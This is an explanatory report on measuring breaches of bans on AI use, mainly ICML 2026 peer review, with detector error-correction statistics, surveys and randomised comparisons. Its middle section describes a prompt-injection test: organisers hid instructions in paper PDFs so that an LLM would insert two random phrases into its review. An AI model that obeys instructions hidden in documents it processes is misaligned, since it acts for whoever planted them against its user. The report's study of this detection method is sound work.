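# Measuring Compliance with Bans on AI Use in Professional Work

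## What counts as breaking a ban on AI use, and how a breach can be measured

Many institutions restrict the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in work where they expect a person's own judgement. Scientific conferences limit how reviewers of submitted papers may use it, law schools bar it from examinations, and courts, hospitals and employers have their own rules. The tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which draft, summarise and criticise text on request. Many people use them despite the rules. It is hard to establish how many, because people who break a rule have a reason to hide it, and because the answer depends heavily on what the rule forbade and what the investigator counted.

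### Reasons and rules

Confidentiality was an early reason for banning AI use. In June 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, barred the scientists who assess its grant applications from using generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) argues that an AI tool needs detailed input to critique a specific application, and that nobody can guarantee where the tool sends or keeps that input.

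Other rules on AI use are concerned with who does the thinking. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, made it their top priority that reviewers should not hand the evaluation of papers to LLMs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), emphasises accountability by holding reviewers responsible for any falsehood that an LLM puts into their reviews. Law schools are also concerned about students' learning. Chris Hoofnagle, who proposed the ban at Berkeley's law school, had seen questionable legal reasoning in a growing number of student assignments, according to ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*.

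The reason behind a rule matters for measurement because it determines when a breach happens. A reviewer breaks a confidentiality rule by uploading the paper to an LLM, even if none of the LLM's answer appears in the review. If the rule is meant to protect judgement, the reviewer breaks it by asking the LLM for the paper's weaknesses, even if they then write every sentence themselves. Either breach may leave no trace in the finished text.

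The rules come in three kinds. A total ban forbids any use of AI for a task. A limited-use rule allows only some uses, typically help with language but not with judgement. A disclosure rule allows use if the person declares it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reviewing rules of conferences and journals and found all three kinds, with much variation within each. For example, among venues that allow help with language only, those of the Association for Computing Machinery forbid reviewers to share a paper's content with an LLM, while *Nature* permits it if the tool is secure.

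One institution can also apply all three kinds of rule at once. Columbia Law School has had a total ban in examinations since August 2026, a limited-use rule for papers (students may ask an LLM to criticise an argument but may not have it do the legal analysis), and a duty to disclose any AI use that contributes to written work. Instructors may replace these defaults with their own, so the rules can differ between courses.

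Whether a reviewer breaches a rule on AI use by writing a paragraph of criticism unaided, after reading the paper, and then pasting it into an LLM to smooth the English depends on the rule. In 2026, ICML ran two rules side by side and told each reviewer which one to follow. This reviewer would have breached Policy A, a total ban, but complied with Policy B, which allowed limited use. ICLR 2026 required disclosure, so the reviewer would have complied only by declaring the LLM use. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who let an LLM edit any portion of the text to submit their original, self-written assessment.

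Even a total ban needs a definition of AI use. ICML's Policy A exempts inadvertent use through search engines and spelling or grammar checkers, whereas Columbia counts the AI features inside Grammarly, a writing-correction program, as AI. Rules that allow limited use require more distinctions. Under ICML's Policy B, a reviewer may ask an LLM to explain a concept in the paper but not to summarise the paper, and I doubt anybody could tell from the finished review which the reviewer had done.

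Measuring AI use is therefore not enough to measure breaches. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure cannot be read as a breach rate, because most people who write web pages are under no rule against using AI.

### Counting people, documents and occasions

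A breach rate can be the share of people or the share of documents with at least one breach, and the two can differ widely. Kim and colleagues count 17,310 reviewers on the main track of ICML 2026, who wrote 90,822 reviews, a little over five each. Suppose that 5% of those reviews involved a breach. The share of reviewers who breached the ban would be about 5% if they did so in every review they wrote, but about 26% if each did so only once.

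Breaches can be counted more finely by counting each occasion of AI use. While writing one review, a person might upload the paper to an AI tool, ask for its weaknesses and then have the tool polish the text. Under a total ban, these three uses are three breaches. A computer log could show all three, but a check on the finished review would reveal at most one.

Surveys can also ask either whether students have ever used an LLM on forbidden work or whether they did so on their last assignment. The share who did so on the last assignment is usually lower and is the better guide to how a rule is working now. The share who have ever done so can't fall over time for a given group, and it counts someone who did so once, years ago, the same as someone who does so weekly. It may also include uses that predate the rule.

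### Ways of finding out

The most direct way to measure breaches is to ask people about their AI use, which researchers call self-report. Some surveys use indirect questioning, which hides each person's answer but still lets the researcher calculate the group's rate. Self-report is also the only method that can detect AI use that leaves no trace, but people may not answer candidly. Agarwal and colleagues asked past ICML reviewers whether they would comply with a ban they disliked, but warned against relying too heavily on the answers, because respondents might want to look moral and people who ignored the survey might be less likely to comply.

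Investigators can instead examine the finished work. They can use a text detector, a program that classifies a text as written by a person, by AI or by both. Sometimes they don't need one because the work contains a trace of AI use, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist.

In a hidden-instruction test, the organiser hides an instruction from human readers in a document, so that an AI given the document includes a recognisable phrase in its output.

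Computer logs record AI use directly, but only on machines or services that the institution can monitor. Some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey proposed that conferences provide a vetted LLM with built-in logging. Its logs would include every use of that LLM, but not the use of other AI tools on a private phone.

The last approach is an experiment that randomly assigns people to a ban or a more permissive rule, then compares their work. The difference between the groups shows how much the ban changes behaviour. It does not by itself give the breach rate, because people who ignore the ban work the same way they would under the more permissive rule.

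### Correcting a flawed test

Any of these methods can miss real breaches, and most can also flag people who complied. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags. (Medical writers usually give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

Suppose an institution with a total ban runs a detector over 10,000 documents. The institution doesn't know it, but 100 of them (1%) breach the ban. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

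| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant documents | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 288 documents, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. Anyone who reports the raw flagged share as the breach rate is therefore badly wrong. The error is easy to undo, though, because the flagged share has a known make-up:

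flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.88 / 88 = 1%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails if a test flags the same share of breaches as of compliant cases, because the denominator is then zero and the flagged share carries no information about the breach rate.

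The formula also works for questionnaires, where sensitivity is the share of rule-breakers who admit to a breach. False confessions are presumably rare. If half of the rule-breakers admit to a breach and nobody confesses falsely, a survey in which 10% of respondents admit to one implies a true rate of 20%. But nobody knows the share who admit it, so most self-reports are best read as minimums.

### Estimating a rate and accusing a person

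A test can be accurate enough to estimate the rate of breaches but far too inaccurate to justify accusing a person. If the institution acted on all 288 flagged documents, only 90 of its accusations (31%) would be correct, and it would wrongly accuse 198 people, assuming one document per person. The correction can remove these errors from the total because their number is predictable over thousands of documents, but it can't identify which 198 documents were wrongly flagged.

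*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook example from medicine. If a test is right 95% of the time and 1% of people have the disease, only 16% of those who test positive are ill. The share is this low because the disease is rare. If 30% of the 10,000 documents were breaches, the same detector would flag 2,700 breaches and 140 compliant documents, so 95% of accusations would be right. For 99% of accusations to be right at a breach rate of 1%, with the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

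Checking several documents per person raises the chance of falsely flagging someone who complied. If each compliant document has a 2% risk of a false flag and the errors are independent, someone who submits five has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false flag. Because the error rate per person differs from the rate per document, an analyst has to measure error rates in the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated checks of AI agents that handle transactions, combines a sensitivity measured per type of fault with a flagged share measured per turn of conversation, so it treats its correction as only an order-of-magnitude illustration.

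The number of false positives also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the same 10,000 documents, with the same 100 breaches, were written under a limited-use rule that allows polishing. Suppose also that a fifth of the compliant writers had an LLM polish their text, and that the detector flags half of those documents. AI was used on them, but the rule allows that use, so each flag is a false positive as evidence of a breach. The compliant documents now yield about 1,150 flags instead of 198, and only 7% of accusations are correct. An analyst who still uses the original 2% false-positive rate in the formula would estimate a breach rate of nearly 12%, when the true rate is 1%.

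ICML's organisers, Agarwal and colleagues, warned that allowing polishing would rule out certain detection tools for finding breaches, and said that a flag would not by itself count as a violation. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue that researchers have no agreed definition of "LLM-generated text", and that even a fairly accurate detector carries serious risks once an institution uses it for discipline.

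### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

The example treats the 90% and the 2% as known, but in practice people estimate both from samples. If the 2% came from a test in which the detector flagged four of 200 documents known to be written by humans, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The table shows the formula's results for the same 2.88% flagged share under different assumptions.

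| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3% | −0.1% |

Sensitivity hardly affects the estimated breach rate here, but the false positive rate affects it greatly. An error of one percentage point in the assumed false positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible, depending on the direction of the error. This problem shrinks as breaches become more common, but when they are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the false positive rate has been measured.

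Uncertainty about false positive rates has undermined prevalence estimates in medical research. In April 2020 a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, found 50 positives, and put the county's infection rate between 2.5% and 4.2% after adjusting for who had taken part. The team estimated the false positive rate from 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter accounted for uncertainty in both the false positive and false negative rates, without adjusting for participation, and got an interval from 0 to 1.8%, so the test results were compatible with almost no infections. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of pregnant women surveyed in East Africa tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that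 uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people.

Analysts have standard ways to report how uncertain a corrected estimate is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, redraws both error rates at random 10,000 times, repeats the correction each time and reports the spread, with estimates below zero set to zero. Such methods account for chance variation in the validation sample, but they do not help if the sample was the wrong kind of text.

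Documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a good source for measuring false positives. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) takes its false positive rate from scientific papers from 2020 to 2022. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022 in the same way and let the error rates differ by language, type of site and length of text. Allowing for language was justified because one detector they tried, Binoculars, had a sensitivity of only 15% on a benchmark of non-English text.

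Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires known breaches, and people who hide their AI use do not volunteer samples. Researchers therefore generate AI text themselves, but as Geng and Poibeau note, this text usually represents the output of the most common and direct prompts. Someone hiding AI use will rewrite, mix and paraphrase, so the real sensitivity is lower than the measured one and the corrected rate is too low. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* assumes that its detectors miss nothing, which makes its estimates minimums.

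A clean result means very little when the check misses most types of fault. The automated check in *Catching One in Five* caught about a fifth of the known types, and it flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. No correction for missed faults can turn that count of zero into an estimate of the batch's true fault rate.

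## Peer review at ICML 2026: catching AI use with hidden instructions

In peer review, researchers read an unpublished paper by others in their field, criticise it and recommend whether to accept it. Most sciences do this through journals, but machine learning relies mainly on conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. ICML 2026, held in Seoul in July, received 24,661 submissions, accepted 26.6% of them and relied on nearly 18,000 reviewers. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", because each submission had to come with one author nominated to review other people's papers. If a reciprocal reviewer broke the rules, the organisers could penalise a paper of their own.

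### A ban that reviewers had accepted

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers asked 500 past reviewers which policy they preferred. Of the 74 who answered, about 40% strongly preferred a total ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. The organisers therefore adopted two policies. Policy A kept the total ban, while Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

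Authors could require Policy A for their paper, and Kim and colleagues report that 29.4% of main-track papers had this requirement. Any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow Policy A too. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% would accept either. ICML's published policy let the organisers move people who preferred B to A if they ran short of reviewers, but they put nobody who strongly preferred B under the ban. On the main track, the only reviewers without a choice were 486 whom area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, invited during the reviewing period. They had to follow the ban, as did the separate, much smaller pool of reviewers for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of presenting new technical results.

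About 63% of reviewers were under Policy A. The great majority of them had said they preferred the ban or would accept it, so a conference that imposed the same ban on everyone would probably have more breaches.

### How the test works

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of its authors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair. The method exploits a weakness of LLMs known as prompt injection. An LLM that receives a document also receives any instructions inside it, and it often follows them as if the user had typed them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' announcement of the results, describe ICML's version, which ran as follows:

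1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases from it at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF to include both phrases in the review. An LLM given the file reads the instruction, but a person looking at the page does not see it.
4. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and asked for a review, the LLM would usually work both phrases into its answer.
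5. Software searched each submitted review for the two phrases that belonged to that paper.
6. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only reporting it.

The organisers did not use a text detector. A match is strong evidence that an LLM processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, which breaches Policy A however small the LLM's contribution. It is weaker evidence of how much of the assessment was the reviewer's own, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

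Rao and colleagues reject the simpler method of searching for wording that LLMs favour and human reviewers rarely use. Even if past reviewers rarely used such wording on average, someone who naturally writes that way would be falsely flagged again and again. Human style also changes, partly because people read so much LLM text, so old reviews are a poor guide to new ones. The organisers instead choose phrases at random, so a reviewer who has neither used an LLM nor seen the instruction can match them only by chance, whatever their writing style.

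### The odds of an innocent match

The number of different pairs in a dictionary of 170,000 phrases is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

The chance of drawing any particular pair is therefore about 1 in 14.4 billion, which the organisers describe as "smaller than one in ten billion".

The chance that an innocent review matches is somewhat higher, because people use some dictionary phrases anyway. In one experiment, Rao and colleagues searched 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for 1,000 rare technical terms. Nearly every review contained at least one, and the average review contained 4.6. A review with eight phrases from ICML's dictionary contains 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), so its chance of an accidental match is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 500 million.

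With some 53,000 reviews under the ban, the organisers needed to know the chance of even one false match among all of them, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. Adding up the chances for the individual reviews gives an upper limit:

family-wise error rate ≤ total number of dictionary pairs in all the reviews / 14.4 billion

The announcement gives the rate as 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, without showing the calculation. By this formula, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 if the reviews contained 1.44 million pairs in total, or 27 per review. A review with about eight dictionary phrases would contain that many. If each review contained just one pair, the limit would be about 1 in 270,000. The organisers' figure is therefore credible even if reviewers used dictionary phrases quite freely. By comparison, a text detector with a false positive rate of 2% would wrongly flag more than 1,000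 of 53,000 compliant reviews.

The test needs a very large set of possible phrases to achieve this. Rao and colleagues mixed 100 LLM-written reviews into 28,028 real ones from ICLR 2024 and allowed a 1% chance of any false flag in the set. The test detected all 100 when the hidden instruction specified an invented citation chosen from 109,989 possibilities, but only four when it specified an opening phrase chosen from 1,200. With so few phrases, chance matches were likely enough that the procedure had to exclude some reviews and phrases before it could flag anything. Neither version flagged a real review.

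The figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only matches that happen by coincidence. A reviewer who finds the instruction and types the phrases as a joke or a protest will always match, and only the human check can protect that person from a false accusation. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the breach, though the announcement does not give a number.

### What the organisers found

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. This was about 1% of all reviews according to the announcement, and 1.5% according to Kim and colleagues. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they use different totals.

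| Flagged under the ban | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 795 reviews | 90,822 reviews on the main track, under either rule | 0.9% |
| 795 reviews | about 53,000 reviews under the ban | 1.5% |
| 506 reviewers | about 11,000 reviewers under the ban | 4.6% |

The 795 flagged reviews include none written under Policy B, so 1.5% is the better measure of how often the test found a breach. The share of reviewers caught is three times as high because most of them had only one or two reviews flagged, and a reviewer typically wrote about five.

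The same test matched about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under Policy B. These matches indicate AI use but not necessarily a breach, because the phrases could enter a review when an LLM that had the paper polished the reviewer's draft, which Policy B allowed. Some reviewers may have had the LLM write the whole review, which Policy B forbade, but the test cannot distinguish the two uses, and the organisers took no action. The match rate was about half as high under the ban, but the ban may not explain the whole difference, because many reviewers had chosen their rule and those who chose the ban were presumably already less inclined to use an LLM.

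Only 51 of the 506 reviewers caught had matches in more than half of their reviews. If a reviewer pasted in LLM output for all five of their reviews, and each review had an independent 80% chance of containing the phrases, the test would flag at least three of them 94% of the time. So most of those caught probably did not submit unedited LLM output for every review. They may have used an LLM for only one or two papers, or removed the phrases from some of their reviews.

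The organisers deleted all the flagged reviews. They removed the 51 reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted all of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because each paper's reciprocal reviewer had broken the ban. There were 398 such reviewers, some of whom had evidently been nominated for more than one paper. The other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

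Agarwal and colleagues first announced that the 497 papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, then corrected the number to 398 on 26 March 2026. The test caught 506 reviewers in total, of whom 398 lost a paper.

### What the test misses

The organisers wrote that the test may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". It works when a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM, the LLM follows the hidden instruction, and the reviewer pastes the answer into the review with both phrases intact. The test misses uses that Policy A also forbade but that leave no trace in the review, such as asking an LLM to explain a proof. It also misses reviewers who gave the LLM only their own draft to polish, because the hidden instruction was in the paper.

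Because the test has practically no false positives, correcting for its errors only requires dividing the flagged share by the test's sensitivity. In the organisers' trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, and dividing 1.5% by 80% gives 1.9%. This corrects only for models that didn't follow the instruction, so it estimates the share of reviews that contained unedited LLM output. Nobody knows the test's sensitivity to all kinds of breach, but it must be far lower, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey afterwards admitted to using an LLM. The 1.5% is therefore a reliable minimum for the full breach rate, but a poor estimate of it.

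The test should also catch fewer reviewers as more of them learn about it, since anyone who knows about the instruction can easily avoid it. The ICML organisers say the test was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. In *ICML: every paper in my review batch contains prompt-injection text*, a post on Reddit's machine-learning forum, one reviewer under the ban described finding the instruction in every assigned paper. The 506 may therefore be mostly people who had not heard about the test or did not think to check for it.

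Changes in the models also affect how well hidden instructions work. Rao and colleagues tested four models that were popular in early 2025, which inserted the invented citation into 98.6% of reviews on average. Other instructions were less reliable: OpenAI's o1-mini included a requested technical term only 45% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never followed instructions hidden by manipulating fonts, although GPT-4o nearly always did. ICML's rate a year later was lower, at over 80%, but ICML asked for two phrases instead of one citation, so the difference does not establish a trend.

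There is still good reason to expect one. Criminals can use hidden instructions to make an AI system leak data or misuse an account, so developers train their models to ignore them, and each improvement makes ICML's test less effective. Several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised the test but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. If a future conference runs the test and catches very few people, the organisers won't know whether reviewers have stopped using LLMs or have just become more careful.

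### Disputes over the trap and the punishment

Shah shared the method with the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, which bars reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Shah replied that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years of work on peer review, because people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort. This is only his impression. ICML's organisers also appealed to trust, but they meant the trust that reviewers betray when they agree to a rule and then break it.

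A more practical objection is that the test can hurt innocent authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to plant instructions of their own, for instance to obtain a favourable review, and makes doing so grounds for rejecting all their submissions. A conscientious reviewer who finds hidden text may therefore blame the authors. The reviewer who posted on Reddit was about to report the first paper before realising that the others had the same text. At NeurIPS, Auer initially rejected a paper for this reason, then reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second one. The NeurIPS committee says it has told every reviewer who raised the matter not to penalise the paper, but that does not help authors whose reviewer marked them down without raising it.

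Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that hidden prompts put too much blame on reviewers and leave the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. She had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS. If the phrases were also the same each time, the test is weaker, because its guarantee against false positives depends on drawing a new, rare combination of phrases for each paper. The NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes also include "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details.

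Rejecting papers was the harshest part of ICML's response, because it also punished co-authors who may have reviewed nothing or fully followed the rule for their own reviews. The organisers' main defence is that everyone had been warned. Under the reviewing policy, a breach could lead to the rejection of reviewers' own submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues repeated the warning in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as submissions opened, saying that a reviewer who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. The organisers then applied a milder version, rejecting only papers for which the person was the nominated reviewer. Without some such penalty, most of those caught would have lost only a review they had not wanted to write.

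Advance notice is a better answer for the reviewer than for the co-authors. In the same post, the organisers urged leaders of research groups to be vigilant about the papers that carry their names. A group leader can read a paper before submission, but can hardly supervise a colleague's reviews, which are confidential.

The penalties also did not match the seriousness of the breach. A reciprocal reviewer with one flagged review could lose a paper that several people had worked on for months, while a non-reciprocal reviewer who had an LLM write every review lost only the reviewing role. Reviewers under Policy B, the permissive rule, faced no risk from the test even if they delegated a whole review. A reviewer who knows this and expects to be tempted to use an LLM now has a reason to choose Policy B next time.

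## Peer review at ICML 2026: one ban measured in three ways

The hidden instructions at ICML 2026 showed only that at least 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban contained LLM output. Kim and colleagues measured AI use at the same conference in two other ways, by surveying reviewers anonymously and by running a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial text detector. They also studied papers and reviewers that the organisers had assigned to the two rules at random, so they could separate the ban's effects from differences in who had chosen it. Seven of the study's eleven authors had helped run the conference, which gave them access that an outsider would lack but also a stake in how its policy looked.

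### What reviewers admitted

The survey went out to reviewers and area chairs in July 2026, about two months after reviewing ended. The organisers left out people they had caught using an LLM under the ban. Of the 1,486 people who completed it, 1,311 were reviewers.

Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. Because the ban was total, this is the share of reviewers who broke it. Of the 425 who said they had been under the permissive rule, 91.5% said they had used an LLM. The rule allowed much of that use, so the breach rate was lower, with 155 reviewers (36.5%) reporting at least one use that it forbade.

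So the permissive rule had the larger share of rule-breakers, probably because a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot to ask about a definition can easily go on to ask about the paper's weaknesses. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions for the authors, which 24.2% of reviewers under the permissive rule did. Under the same rule, 16.2% had the LLM write an outline or some of the review, and 14.8% had it point out what was good or bad about the paper.

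The 36.5% is probably too low even if everyone answered truthfully. Another 40.7% had an LLM check the paper's technical correctness. Kim and colleagues did not count this because the rule did not mention it, but ICML's policy forbade reviewers from delegating "judgement and critique". The survey's list of uses also omitted two that the policy forbade: asking for a summary of the paper, and uploading it to a service that might train on it.

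People may also report this kind of use inaccurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said about their AI use with chat logs that they then donated. The study covered personal questions, not professional work. When handing a judgement to the AI was one of a person's three most common uses in the logs, 49% of the time they
left it out of their own account or put it near the bottom. For other kinds of use, the figure was 19%.

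Reviewers subject to the ban had already answered the same question with their names attached. ICML's review form required them to affirm that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy, and repeated the warning about their own papers. The 165 had presumably all affirmed this. A declaration like this may deter some people, but it is useless for measuring compliance.

The anonymous answers are better evidence, but they have several weaknesses. Only about 7% of the reviewers under the ban responded. Respondents were also more conscientious than average. ICML gave Gold awards to a quarter of its reviewers, but award winners made up 41% of respondents. Reweighting for awards barely changes the breach rates, which become 23.3% under the ban and 35.9% under the permissive rule. But reweighting can't correct for people who ignored the survey because they had something to hide.

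Another 124 reviewers said they were unsure which rule they had been under, and 30 skipped the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten and others did not want to say. Subtracting the known users from the total leaves about 108 LLM users among these 154 people, or 70%. If all 154 had been under the ban, the breach rate would rise from 22.5% to 31%.

The answers could also overstate violations. The question asked about using an LLM "at any point" and did not repeat the ban's exemption for search engines and grammar checkers, so a few people may have reported something the rule allowed.

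Before the conference, Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their own small survey that breaches of a ban would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". A rate of 22.5% might just about fit that description, but the detector results do not.

### What the detector found

Kim and colleagues first sampled 800 reviews from every combination of paper rule and reviewer rule, and weighted the results to represent all main-track reviews. Pangram classed 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%), compared with 37.0% (31.3% to 42.7%) for papers under the permissive rule. It classed the rest as AI-generated or as a mixture.

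Everyone who reviewed a paper under the ban was also bound by it, so the remaining 47.8% estimates the share of reviews that broke the ban. The corresponding 63.0% for papers under the permissive rule is not a breach rate, because that rule allowed reviewers to polish their text with an LLM. Some reviewers of those papers were also under the ban, so the 63.0% covers reviews written under both rules.

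By this measure, authors who had insisted on the ban, refusing any use of LLMs, gained little from it. Pangram classed 50.6% of the reviews of their papers as human-written, so about half apparently contained some LLM text. The share classed as human-written was 58.8% for papers that the organisers had moved to the ban at random, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures contradict the survey. If 47.8% of reviews under the ban contained AI text, and reviewers each wrote about the same number, then at least about 48% of reviewers must have used AI, more than twice the share who admitted it.

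For detector error alone to explain the gap between the survey's 22.5% and Pangram's 47.8%, Pangram would have had to misclassify a third of the human-written reviews. This assumes that the 22.5% used an LLM in every review they wrote and that Pangram caught all of it. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the figure is a quarter.

Tests of Pangram have not found a false positive rate near a third. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran it on human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier, and it flagged none of them. Pangram may have been trained on those reviews, and people write differently now, so its false positive rate at ICML could well have been above zero, but a rate of a third is hard to believe. When Saha and colleagues had an LLM polish human-written reviews, Pangram classified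 74.7% of them as human, so under a ban it is more likely to miss breaches than to overcount them.

The survey figure is therefore probably much too low, though not everyone who contributed to the error necessarily lied. Part of the error arises because the organisers excluded the 506 people caught by the hidden instructions. Adding them back raises the rate from 22.5% to about 26%. Some reviewers may also have had their text rewritten by an assistant built into their browser or word processor without thinking of it as an LLM.

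People also underestimate how readily they turn to AI. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% then did. The experiment tested prediction rather than memory, but people who don't notice small uses won't report them afterwards either.

Shame is another possibility. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported on a University of Chicago survey in which students put their own AI use 30 points below that of their peers. The researchers suspect that students are ashamed to admit using AI, but KQED points out that students may also overestimate their peers' use. ICML's reviewers had more reason to be ashamed than most students, since nearly all of them had agreed to the ban.

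### What the ban itself changed

None of the comparisons so far shows how much AI use the ban prevented. Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written when reviewers preferred the ban and got it, and 29.0% when they preferred the permissive rule and got it. The gap is 30 percentage points, but most people who ask for a ban on LLMs use them less anyway.

The same problem affects any study that only observes what reviewers did. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. At first, LLM-assisted reviews seemed to treat LLM-assisted papers differently from other papers, but the pattern changed once the researchers accounted for paper quality.

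Random assignment removes this problem. ICML's policy had told reviewers in advance that the organisers might assign some of them to a rule at random, within their stated preferences. The organisers selected, from the 8,387 reviewers who would accept either rule, those whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of these reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including their fondness for LLMs.

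Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. The ban therefore raised the share of human-written reviews by 12.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly six points. This is less than half the 30-point gap between reviewers who had chosen their own rule, which suggests most of that gap came from differences between the people who chose each rule.

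The ban changed behaviour, but Pangram still flagged AI text in slightly more than half of the reviews by people randomly assigned to it. These reviewers had no strong preference about which rule they followed, so the experiment can't show how a ban would affect those who preferred the permissive rule. Those reviewers have more AI use to give up and are probably less willing to do so.

### Scores and decisions

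The organisers also randomised papers. Of the 16,877 whose authors allowed the permissive rule, they moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. Comparing the two groups helps show whether a paper fares differently when LLMs are forbidden.

| Average outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
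| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Decisions, scores and confidence were practically the same under both rules. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference.

This comparison is somewhat diluted because papers under the permissive rule had reviewers of both kinds. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the randomly assigned reviewers directly, on 940 papers that had at least one from each group. Reviews by those under the permissive rule were 199 characters longer. The two groups' scores differed by only 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings did not favour either group.

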